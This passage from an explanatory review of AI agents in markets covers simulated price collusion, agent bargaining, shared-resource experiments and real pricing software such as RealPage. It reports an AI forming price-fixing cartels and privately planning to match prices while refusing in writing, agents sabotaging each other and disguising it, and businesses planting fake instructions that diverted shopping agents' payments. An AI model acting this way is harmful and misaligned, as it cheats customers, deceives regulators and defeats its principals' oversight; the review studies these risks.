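| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

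Four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% above the competitive price, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four agents built on a different DeepSeek model. Four Claude sellers charged over 40% above it. The finding that four sellers are nearly enough to restore competition may therefore apply more to DeepSeek's models than to language models in general.

The GPT sellers' prices fluctuated above the monopoly level and never settled, which hurt customers without making the sellers much money. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, so each earned less than half of what it would have made under competition. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

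### Does a mix of models protect buyers?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers usually break up collusion, but Lee finds no general effect. The index averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee also summarises another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which firms chose how much to sell instead of what to charge. Pairs of models from different companies limited their sales about as much as pairs of the same model.

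These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed the agents' goals, their information, or the basic learning method. When they changed only the size of the model, prices stayed almost as high. Lee gave every model the same goal and the same information. Mixing models from different companies adds less diversity than mixing goals, so it might not protect a city much from high prices if every shop asks its model to maximise long-run profit.

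In Lee's markets, the result depended on which models were selling. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped reacting. Markets with two Gemini sellers started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices. Among the mixed markets, only the one with one seller of each model was clearly more competitive than the single-model average. The effects for individual pairs were too uncertain to rely on.

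The seller that pulled the price up did not profit most from it. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Bichler and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which one agent set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. Lee sees a problem for the law, because a court that looks for the firm that raised the price will find one that gained little, and if it looks for the largest gain instead, it may find a firm that never raised its price.

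### Cartels among vending machines

Agents in the pricing game can only choose a price, but Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gives agents a whole simulated business to run. In its Vending-Bench test, a model operates a vending machine for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers and trying to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

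AI models have repeatedly formed price cartels in Vending-Bench. Futurism reported one formed by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In separate business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's summary of the results, *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

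NeuronFeed also describes a run in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A regulator who read the emails would have seen no sign of that plan.

Some of these cartels were fragile. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in that round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. One round can't establish that breaking a price agreement is profitable.

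### Forcing a seller to cheat

In a stable cartel nobody cheats, so the prices don't show what would happen to a seller that did. To find out, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, pause a simulated market and copy everything in it, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that will influence their later choices. In the copy, they force one seller to lower its price for a single round. They then run both markets and compare what the other seller does in each.

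Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the audit cuts one price by 10%, to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0. A response slightly above 0 is not punishment, because even a seller that maximizes only the current round's profit lowers its price when it expects its rival to charge less. In this game, that seller's response would be about 0.3 to 0.4. A response counts as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

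To check the audit, Tran and Yu ran it on agents told to ignore the future, which have no reason to punish. They also multiplied every price and cost by ten, as if the market had switched to another currency. Agents with a real strategy would get the same index afterwards, so a change in the index suggests that the agents are following a fixed habit about numbers. Finally, they ran the audit on agents known to punish, to make sure it would detect them.

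Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues responded to a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money. Versions of the small model Qwen3-8B instructed to punish price cuts also responded strongly. But of nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices without such instructions, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts. Many of the others kept prices high for no strategic reason. Changing the currency moved the index in six of seven tests with open models, and the models often did not respond to a price cut.

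When a competitor cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 followed with a cut of almost the same size (a response of 1.01), whereas a seller maximising only the current round's profit would have responded by 0.37. Its written plans often included a rule to match the competitor's cut but not go below it. Shops that promise to match any lower price follow a similar rule, which discourages rivals from cutting prices because a cut wins customers only briefly. However, only two of GPT-5.2's eight runs reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. The evidence that cutting prices was unprofitable was also weak, so the verdict rests mainly on how strongly the model responded.

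The agents' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. Some of the open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but never retaliated. This is compatible with Fish and colleagues' finding that writing about concern over price wars makes an agent charge more. Such concern may keep an agent from cutting its price even if its rival would never retaliate. Tran and Yu do undermine another piece of Fish and colleagues' evidence, a statistical tendency for each firm's price to follow the other's previous price. An agent instructed to ignore the future produced the same pattern.

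### Identical prices, different sellers

The clearest case for the audit comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that Tran and Yu trained by rewarding it for profit. When trained against a copy of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup close to the competitive one, whatever its rival charged. They also trained one version against a program that always copied the model's last price, and another against a program that kept undercutting it.

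Both of these versions learned to charge about 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price. When two copies of the same version met, each earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The two markets looked the same in prices and profits, but the versions responded differently to price cuts. The version that had practised against the copying program had learned only not to cut its own price. It ignored cuts by others, so a seller that cut by 10% gained 39% of a round's competitive profit. The version that had practised against the undercutter matched every cut, and the same 10% cut lost money.

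Even that enforcement worked in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the language models learned on its own to wage the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutter, because they hardly ever tried it. Q-learning programs, which try everything, did learn it, but they needed about thirty times as much experience.

Tran and Yu didn't test Claude or Gemini, the models with the highest profits in Lee's single-model markets. Lee found that after the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers that were undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Lee observed these reactions without forcing any price cuts, but they suggest that little deterred sellers from undercutting. In Lee's game, a firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three kept theirs unchanged would raise its profit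 by about 70%.

### Why enforcement matters if buyers pay the same

A price of 2.00 costs a customer the same however it was set. For this reason, Keppo and colleagues argue that authorities should worry about high prices and not about the reasoning behind them, which nobody can fully observe. That is sensible for deciding whether buyers have been harmed, but it helps less in deciding what to do.

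If rivals don't punish price cuts, any seller can make money by undercutting a high price. Each firm's owner then has a reason to use a better pricing program, and such a program, or one new competitor that tests a lower price, could bring prices down. If rivals punish every cut, a better program will only learn faster that cutting is unprofitable. A regulator would then have to weaken the punishment, perhaps by limiting how quickly sellers can see and respond to each other's prices.

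High prices that nobody enforces could still last. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop software that makes large mistakes, but a firm whose agent charges too much may never learn that it could earn more if its rivals are making the same modest profit. Courts may also struggle with such cases, because competition law generally requires an agreement. Agents that each picked a high price and kept it don't appear to have made one, unlike Anthropic's agents, which set price floors in messages to each other.

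### Simulated traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, studies Q-learning programs that trade on private information in financial markets. Two traders know what an asset is worth. Other investors buy and sell at random, and a dealer who sees only the total of all orders sets the price. A large order moves the price against the trader who placed it, so both informed traders earn more if both trade less. In Tran and Yu's version, the most profitable arrangement is for each to trade about a quarter less than under competition, which raises their profits by an eighth.

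Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs learned to limit their trading. When there was little random trading, they could detect and punish a rival that traded too much. When there was a lot, they limited their trading by mistake. Large orders sometimes lost money through bad luck, and a program that had rated them as bad stopped placing them, so it never learned that they usually make money.

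Tran and Yu's audit confirmed the mistake. Their Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but when one of them traded more, the other did not react, and the extra trading was profitable. Programs that considered only the current round, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, restricted their trading even more. When there was little random trading, the other trader did react, but too weakly to make the extra trading unprofitable.

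None of the language models traded like a cartel unless told to. Some appeared to, because they placed orders of roughly the same size however busy the market was. For example, the same two Qwen3-8B traders scored −5.1 on the index in a quiet market, which indicates far more aggressive trading than under competition, and 1.4 in a busy one, which is higher than a perfect cartel would score.

### What the simulated markets leave out

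In the pricing game, a formula determines what customers buy. The simulated customers don't search longer when prices rise, stay loyal to a brand or haggle, and high profits never attract new firms. New firms alone could undo many of the unenforced high prices. On the other hand, real sellers may serve the same customers for years and have many ways to communicate, which could help keep prices high. Prices remained high when Fish and colleagues added random demand and unequal products, but agents that set prices in real shops and petrol stations face much messier conditions.

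Most runs with language models last between 100 and 300 rounds, which is less than a year for a shop that changes its prices daily. Runs this short can end before prices settle. In two of GPT-5.2's eight runs, prices were still falling when Tran and Yu stopped at round 100. But Lee's longer trial runs showed that Claude and Gemini markets had settled well before round 200.

The experimenters also chose each firm's model. A real firm would look at the results and might switch. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers earned more, so the Gemini sellers would have a reason to switch to DeepSeek. If they all did, Lee's figures suggest that the profit index would fall from 0.73 to 0.24, and customers would get most of the benefit.

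## Experiments with agents that bargain, shop and share resources

Some other experiments replace the pricing game's formula with buyers who have their own agents. In others, agents compete for an audience or share a limited supply.

### A market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that the company ran for a week among 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each of them briefly about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. Each person then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking with their owners. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. People then met to swap the goods.

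Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel with the same people and goods, but only this one counted. In this market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Participants learned about this only after completing a survey at the end.

The stronger model, Opus, did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given an average price of about $20 and a median of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference after Anthropic accounted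 for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The survey also showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, though, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

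The money Haiku's users lost went to the colleagues they traded with. This is some evidence of exclusion, because people who couldn't afford a good agent would lose a little on every deal without knowing it. There is also a hint of a race. By Anthropic's estimates, switching to Opus earns a seller $2.68 more and saves a buyer $2.45, but if both switch, the price changes by only 23 cents. Both could then pay for the more expensive model and gain almost nothing, unless stronger agents also find worthwhile trades that weaker ones miss.

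All of these results come from volunteers at an AI company who traded with colleagues for small sums. No firms took part, and nobody had much reason to deceive anyone. Anthropic also warns that the price differences may be overstated if Opus agents were better at picking promising deals.

### The first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. For example, a customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask their agents about prices and facilities, and buy the complete order as cheaply as possible. An order had no value if anything was missing.

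GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search returned the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to write their own searches. As the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available.

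Agents also accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. Restaurants in such a market would gain more by buying faster computers than by improving their food, so they would compete on speed and customers would get worse meals. But the simulated restaurants couldn't learn from experience, so this race is a prediction, not an observed result.

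Some businesses cheated by inventing awards, claiming that rival restaurants were making people ill, or putting text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than conflicting aims, and newer models may make fewer of those mistakes.

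### Platforms that learn an agent's weaknesses

A mistake that an agent makes reliably is an opportunity for somebody else. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates six sellers on one shopping platform. Their products differ in quality and have fixed prices. Each seller can dress up its description and bid for a better place in the list, while the platform decides how much the ranking depends on bids and how much on quality. The sellers and the platform learn separately by Q-learning and never communicate. Affonso measures the buyer's gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

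| Who learns | Buyer's gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (honest descriptions, ranking by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +10% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27% |
| Sellers and platform | 0.191 | −37% |

For comparison, choosing a product at random would give the buyer 0.135. Sellers alone did no harm because the better ones earned more per sale and could afford more persuasion, which steered buyers towards better products. In a further test, persuasion hurt buyers only when the ranking depended entirely on bids, and giving quality a third of the weight was enough to prevent the harm.

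The shopping agent in this simulation is a formula rather than a language model, and it strongly favours products near the top of the list. First place adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the best product's advantage over the worst in quality and price adds only about 0.05. Affonso based the formula partly on tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a page 77% of the time. But when Bansal and colleagues offered agents three identical restaurants, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three positions in the list. This difference matters because the extra harm from sellers and the platform learning together almost vanished when Affonso removed the agent's biases.

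Affonso calls this collusion, though nobody raises a price or punishes a rival, and sellers' profits fall too. It looks more like a race in which sellers spend money to outdo each other, the platform collects some of that money, and buyers get worse products.

### Do people without an assistant pay more?

Many firms advertise a low price and make up the difference with fees that inattentive customers pay. If AI assistants help some customers avoid the fees, firms may raise the advertised price for everyone, and people without an assistant would then pay for other people's savings. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) looked for this effect in a simulated car rental market where language models played the renters, the assistants and the six rental firms.

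Firms charged only about $70 a day for rentals that cost them $80. They made up the difference with a refuelling fee and an add-on that renters had to cancel online before a deadline. Renters looked at the terms on most days, yet without help they cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. That rose to 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them. It was 93% with an assistant that only gave advice, because renters followed a concrete plan when they had one.

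Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day when firms couldn't change their prices and fees in response, and $8.70 when firms could. Of that $8.70, $3.70 was unrelated to fees and arose because renters without an assistant sometimes failed to book a car and had to take taxis.

Huang and Xiao had forecast, from a simpler model of the same market, that people without assistants would pay $3.60 a day more. Across 30 simulated markets, people without assistants paid 38 cents more, with a margin of error of plus or minus 94 cents. Firms raised the daily rate by $4.40, but they also eliminated fees, which offset most of the increase. In the first ten markets, the overall increase was $1.71, which was barely statistically significant, but there was no increase in the next twenty.

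So the firms bore most of the cost, which is mild evidence against exclusion. However, the simulated renters opened the small print on over 80% of days, while at most about 1% of real online shoppers open it. Firms could also resist more strongly than most of these did. In a test where renters had to cancel by phone, the assistants' success rate dropped to 13%.

### Winning an audience

Sellers can also train their agents to be more persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Moloch, from another essay by Scott Alexander, is a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, compared two versions of each text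 and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, on the audience's comments too. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the results for false claims.

The paper's summary sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. The table pairs each gain with the change in false claims for the same model and method, using the variant with comments:

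| Model and task | Wins against untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where false claims nearly tripled. In one post, it put the death toll of a bombing at 80 instead of at least 78. About three more of Llama's sales pitches in a thousand were deceptive, which could be chance, and its social media posts became more accurate. But harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure that El and Zou tested, which also covered populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The gains extended beyond simulated audiences, as real people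 preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

It is less clear that competition caused the deception. During training, both versions of each text came from the same model and no rival responded, so a monopolist that trained its model to sell more might get the same result. Competition matters once a rival copies the method. Each then wins half the time again, but the audience gets more false claims from both. Such a race would harm the misled customers and voters, as well as everyone else who lives with the election result.

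These main results come from two small models far weaker than today's best, so they don't show how a frontier model would respond to the same training. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini, but OpenAI's system rejected the election material. They found no similar restriction on training for sales or social media. Huang and Xiao cite other research in which deployed agents distort the truth when they have an incentive to, so the problem may not depend on this kind of training.

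### Fishing in a shared lake

Agents can also harm each other by using up a resource they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced a widely used test of this called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

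The agents can each catch 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and they catch the last fish in the third month. Each agent has then caught 32 tons in total, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year at 10 tons a month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53% of runs, and many of the others destroyed it in the first month. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Having each agent consider what would happen if everybody did the same also helped. When a greedy newcomer joined a group that had been fishing for three months, GPT-4o's success rate dropped to 33%. All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

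Newer models still overuse resources in some conditions. *Draining the Energy Commons* put four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 in charge of four households that shared an electricity reserve. The copies couldn't communicate with each other. When the reserve could refill as fast as the households needed, all three models preserved it. When it could regain at most 9.2 kilowatt-hours a round and the households needed 11, all three ran it down, although they could have saved it by switching off some appliances.

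This experiment is weaker evidence of a race than the one with ten delivery trucks, where selfishness alone guaranteed the bad result. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it at 90%. The models behaved like the less patient households and mostly harmed their own later supply. They could have avoided the damage by planning further ahead, without caring about each other.

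*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a 2026 extension of GovSim, lets the fishing agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the harshest setting, where the lake can't support all five agents, the paper reports that they readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing a member but almost never passed them. Whether that counts as a failure is debatable, since many people would also hesitate to pass such a law and might not want agents that did it easily.

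### When every copy has the same idea

Anthropic saw a more extreme kind of overuse when it asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. An agent can get ahead by asking more often, but when all the agents do it, none gets ahead and the requests clog the system. This is the clearest race in any of these experiments, and outside the laboratory it would leave the agents' principals with delays and wasted computing. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent fewer requests, so the result is better evidence of wasted effort than of lost work.

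Such a race starts suddenly among copies of one model, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. A language model's response depends on its training, its instructions and what it has read so far. Two agents that share all three have the same probability of giving any particular response, so if one response is much more likely than the others, both will usually give it. In a writing workshop that Anthropic set up, several agents independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do well by cooperating but each gains by betraying the others, all the agents switched to betrayal at the same moment. People facing the same choice would probably have made a wider range of mistakes, and some would have made none.

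Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, explain why copies of an AI agent find it hard to make different choices. Suppose two copies must each pick a different ball from eight on a table, at the same time and without talking. If both pick the most obvious ball, they fail every time. As long as they choose with the same odds, the best they can do is give every ball an equal chance, and they still pick the same one one time in eight. Five copies choosing this way all pick different balls only about one time in five.

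Guessing what the other agent will do is unreliable when the agents are copies, because each one just repeats its own reasoning when it imagines the other's. When agents had to choose different targets, their guesses about each other were right only about 30% of the time. Yuan and colleagues had more success by giving each agent a public label, such as Leader or Follower, and having it work out how a team should divide the task and which part belongs to its label. The agents' similarity then helps, because copies tend to arrive at the same plan. In GovSim, this method produced a total harvest of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict each other. It would be harder to use with agents that work for rival firms, since they would first have to agree on who gets which label.

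Copies can also conflict when their orders are incompatible. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without mentioning that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other out, killed each other's programs and disguised their own sabotage as another agent's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Several groups held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave up. That is better than sabotage, but nobody consulted the two principals who didn't get what they asked for.

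### Loans, votes and broken promises

Agents can start depending on each other without instructions about trade or politics. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) created 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, loses 3 a day plus a little each time it uses its model, and drops out when it has none left. Three computer security puzzles appear each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents can talk, hold elections and give each other energy, but they aren't instructed to lend, bargain or be fair.

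The agents lent energy, rescued others who were about to run out, and traded votes for work. One candidate promised a supporter one of the day's three tasks, won, and gave all three to other agents. It later wrote, "I made you a promise and I broke it". In a separate world without paid work, the agents talked and voted but never gave each other anything.

In the main comparison, the elected leader assigned the puzzles in six worlds. In six others, the elected leader had only a title, and the system assigned puzzles at random. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality in work and energy was higher in their worlds. But they also left fewer puzzles unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work averaged 4.2 days, compared with 5.7 under random assignment.

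Zhang and Shang then removed the effects of energy in four worlds, so that no agent could drop out. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in matching worlds. The agents still competed for office and for control over the puzzles, and the longest exclusion grew by almost four days.

The exclusion here harmed other agents, and no people were involved. The behaviour is also less spontaneous than it may seem, because the designers supplied the elections, the paid work and the means of transferring energy, and the models had learned from human writing, which is full of loans and campaign promises. The agents were also poor. In the 12 main worlds they solved only 62 puzzles in total and lasted about 11 days on average, so their behaviour may be better evidence about rationing in a crisis than about a rich economy that no longer needs everyone's work.

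## Pricing, trading and hiring systems already in use

Petrol stations, landlords and share traders have used pricing and trading software for years, and since 2023 many jobseekers have used language models to write their applications. Most of this software is simpler than the agents in the experiments, but it affects real customers and real money. It is also harder to study, because companies rarely announce when they start using it and researchers can't rerun a year of petrol sales without it to compare the results.

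### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. The aim was to help drivers find cheap petrol, but pricing software can read the same data. Such software became widely available to stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on competition.

No list of adopters exists, so the researchers looked for stations whose behaviour changed suddenly. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to local weather. They found the week when each of these four measures changed most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two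 of the changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy pricing software may also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, an ambitious manager might install it and also raise margins for unrelated reasons. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for a decision by headquarters, which a single manager doesn't control. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin by about 15%. The margin is the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost, so the price itself rose by a much smaller percentage.

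The average hides a large difference between local markets. These figures come from a 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which treated each postcode area as a market:

| Stations in the area | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No clear change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
| Two | Both | +3.2 cents a litre (38%) |

Where two rival stations both adopted the pricing software, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. When a station with no local rival adopted it, the station's average margin didn't change and its highest prices fell, which was a small benefit to drivers. This suggests that better demand prediction alone didn't cause the price rise, since it should have helped the station without a rival too.

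The timing also points to weaker competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which fits how slowly the programs learned in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Faster reactions were one of the signs used to identify adopters, which explains part of this finding but not why only the response to price cuts changed.

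The draft identified adopters by three habits instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average margin increase at 9%. The average therefore depends heavily on who counts as an adopter, but the result for markets where every station adopted barely changed between versions. A more serious worry is that a brand's headquarters may have changed its whole pricing strategy when it bought the software, and the method would then attribute the effects of both changes to the software. The researchers also couldn't tell whether two rivals used the same program. That might matter a lot, because some pricing programs keep prices high only against copies of themselves, as in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024).

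### Rents and the RealPage cases

Many large American landlords use software that recommends rents. The biggest supplier, RealPage, collected data from its customers, including unpublished rents and discounts, and used it to suggest a price for each flat. The petrol stations' programs may have had to learn how their rivals behave, whereas RealPage's customers could take advice from one company that held private data from many of them.

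This kind of software could affect rents by reacting faster to the market than a human manager would, or by recommending the rents that maximise its customers' combined profit, as a cartel would. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate these two effects. They searched press releases, old industry surveys and social media profiles to find out which management companies used the software, then compared those companies' buildings with similar ones nearby from 2005 to 2019.

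| | Downturn | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| If the software only reacts faster | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
| If it only coordinates landlords | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
| What happened | Lower rents, fewer empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |

In the downturn from 2008 to 2010, when many tenants had lost income, buildings with the software charged less and filled more of their flats, which is good evidence of a benefit. The recovery fits both explanations, so Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination in other ways. Landlords using a program charged more and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where many other landlords used the same program, while a competing program's popularity made no clear difference. The researchers also modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between flats, and found that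 rents in buildings with the same software looked more like those of landlords maximising joint profit than those of landlords acting alone.

They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the rent of each flat in 2019. The paper gives a national total of about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on its 4.2 million flats comes to only $1.26 billion. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was much higher, at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. That total implies about 4.5 million flats, so the difference between the two estimates comes almost entirely from the monthly increase.

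The economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol give an argument for the lower number in a piece published by PYMNTS. When one landlord raises the rent, a rival whose building is nearly full has little room for the tenants who leave. Landlords with nearly full buildings therefore take few tenants from each other, and gain little by agreeing not to compete for them. A landlord acting alone may also leave a flat empty for a while in the hope of a better offer, so empty flats don't prove coordination. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) adds that shared information can change rents even if every landlord is still competing.

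None of this settles whether anybody broke the law, and Calder-Wang and Kim say they don't try to judge that. Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. As part of the settlement, it agreed to train its software only on private data at least a year old.

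RealPage then argued that this deal also ended the states' claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that a court refused to dismiss the states' case around the end of September 2026. The states allege that RealPage pushed managers to accept its recommendations automatically. One landlord, LivCor, has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents. The District of Columbia's separate case was due for trial in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

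The tenants' own case ended in settlements of nearly $360 million, which a court has approved (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That equals about three and a half months of the extra rent implied by the lower estimate. If that estimate is roughly right, a landlord could have gained much more in extra rent than it paid as its share of the settlements.

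### Project Nessie

A single firm that knows how its rivals' software will respond might raise prices across a market without sharing data with anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon did this with an algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the lawsuit, Nessie predicted which products other online shops would reprice to match Amazon. Amazon allegedly raised its prices on those products, kept them high once the others had followed, and made more than $1 billion this way. The FTC also says that Amazon paused Nessie during big sales events, when shoppers and journalists were paying closer attention.

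Amazon says the FTC grossly mischaracterises Nessie. According to the company, the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, but it didn't work as intended and was scrapped years ago.

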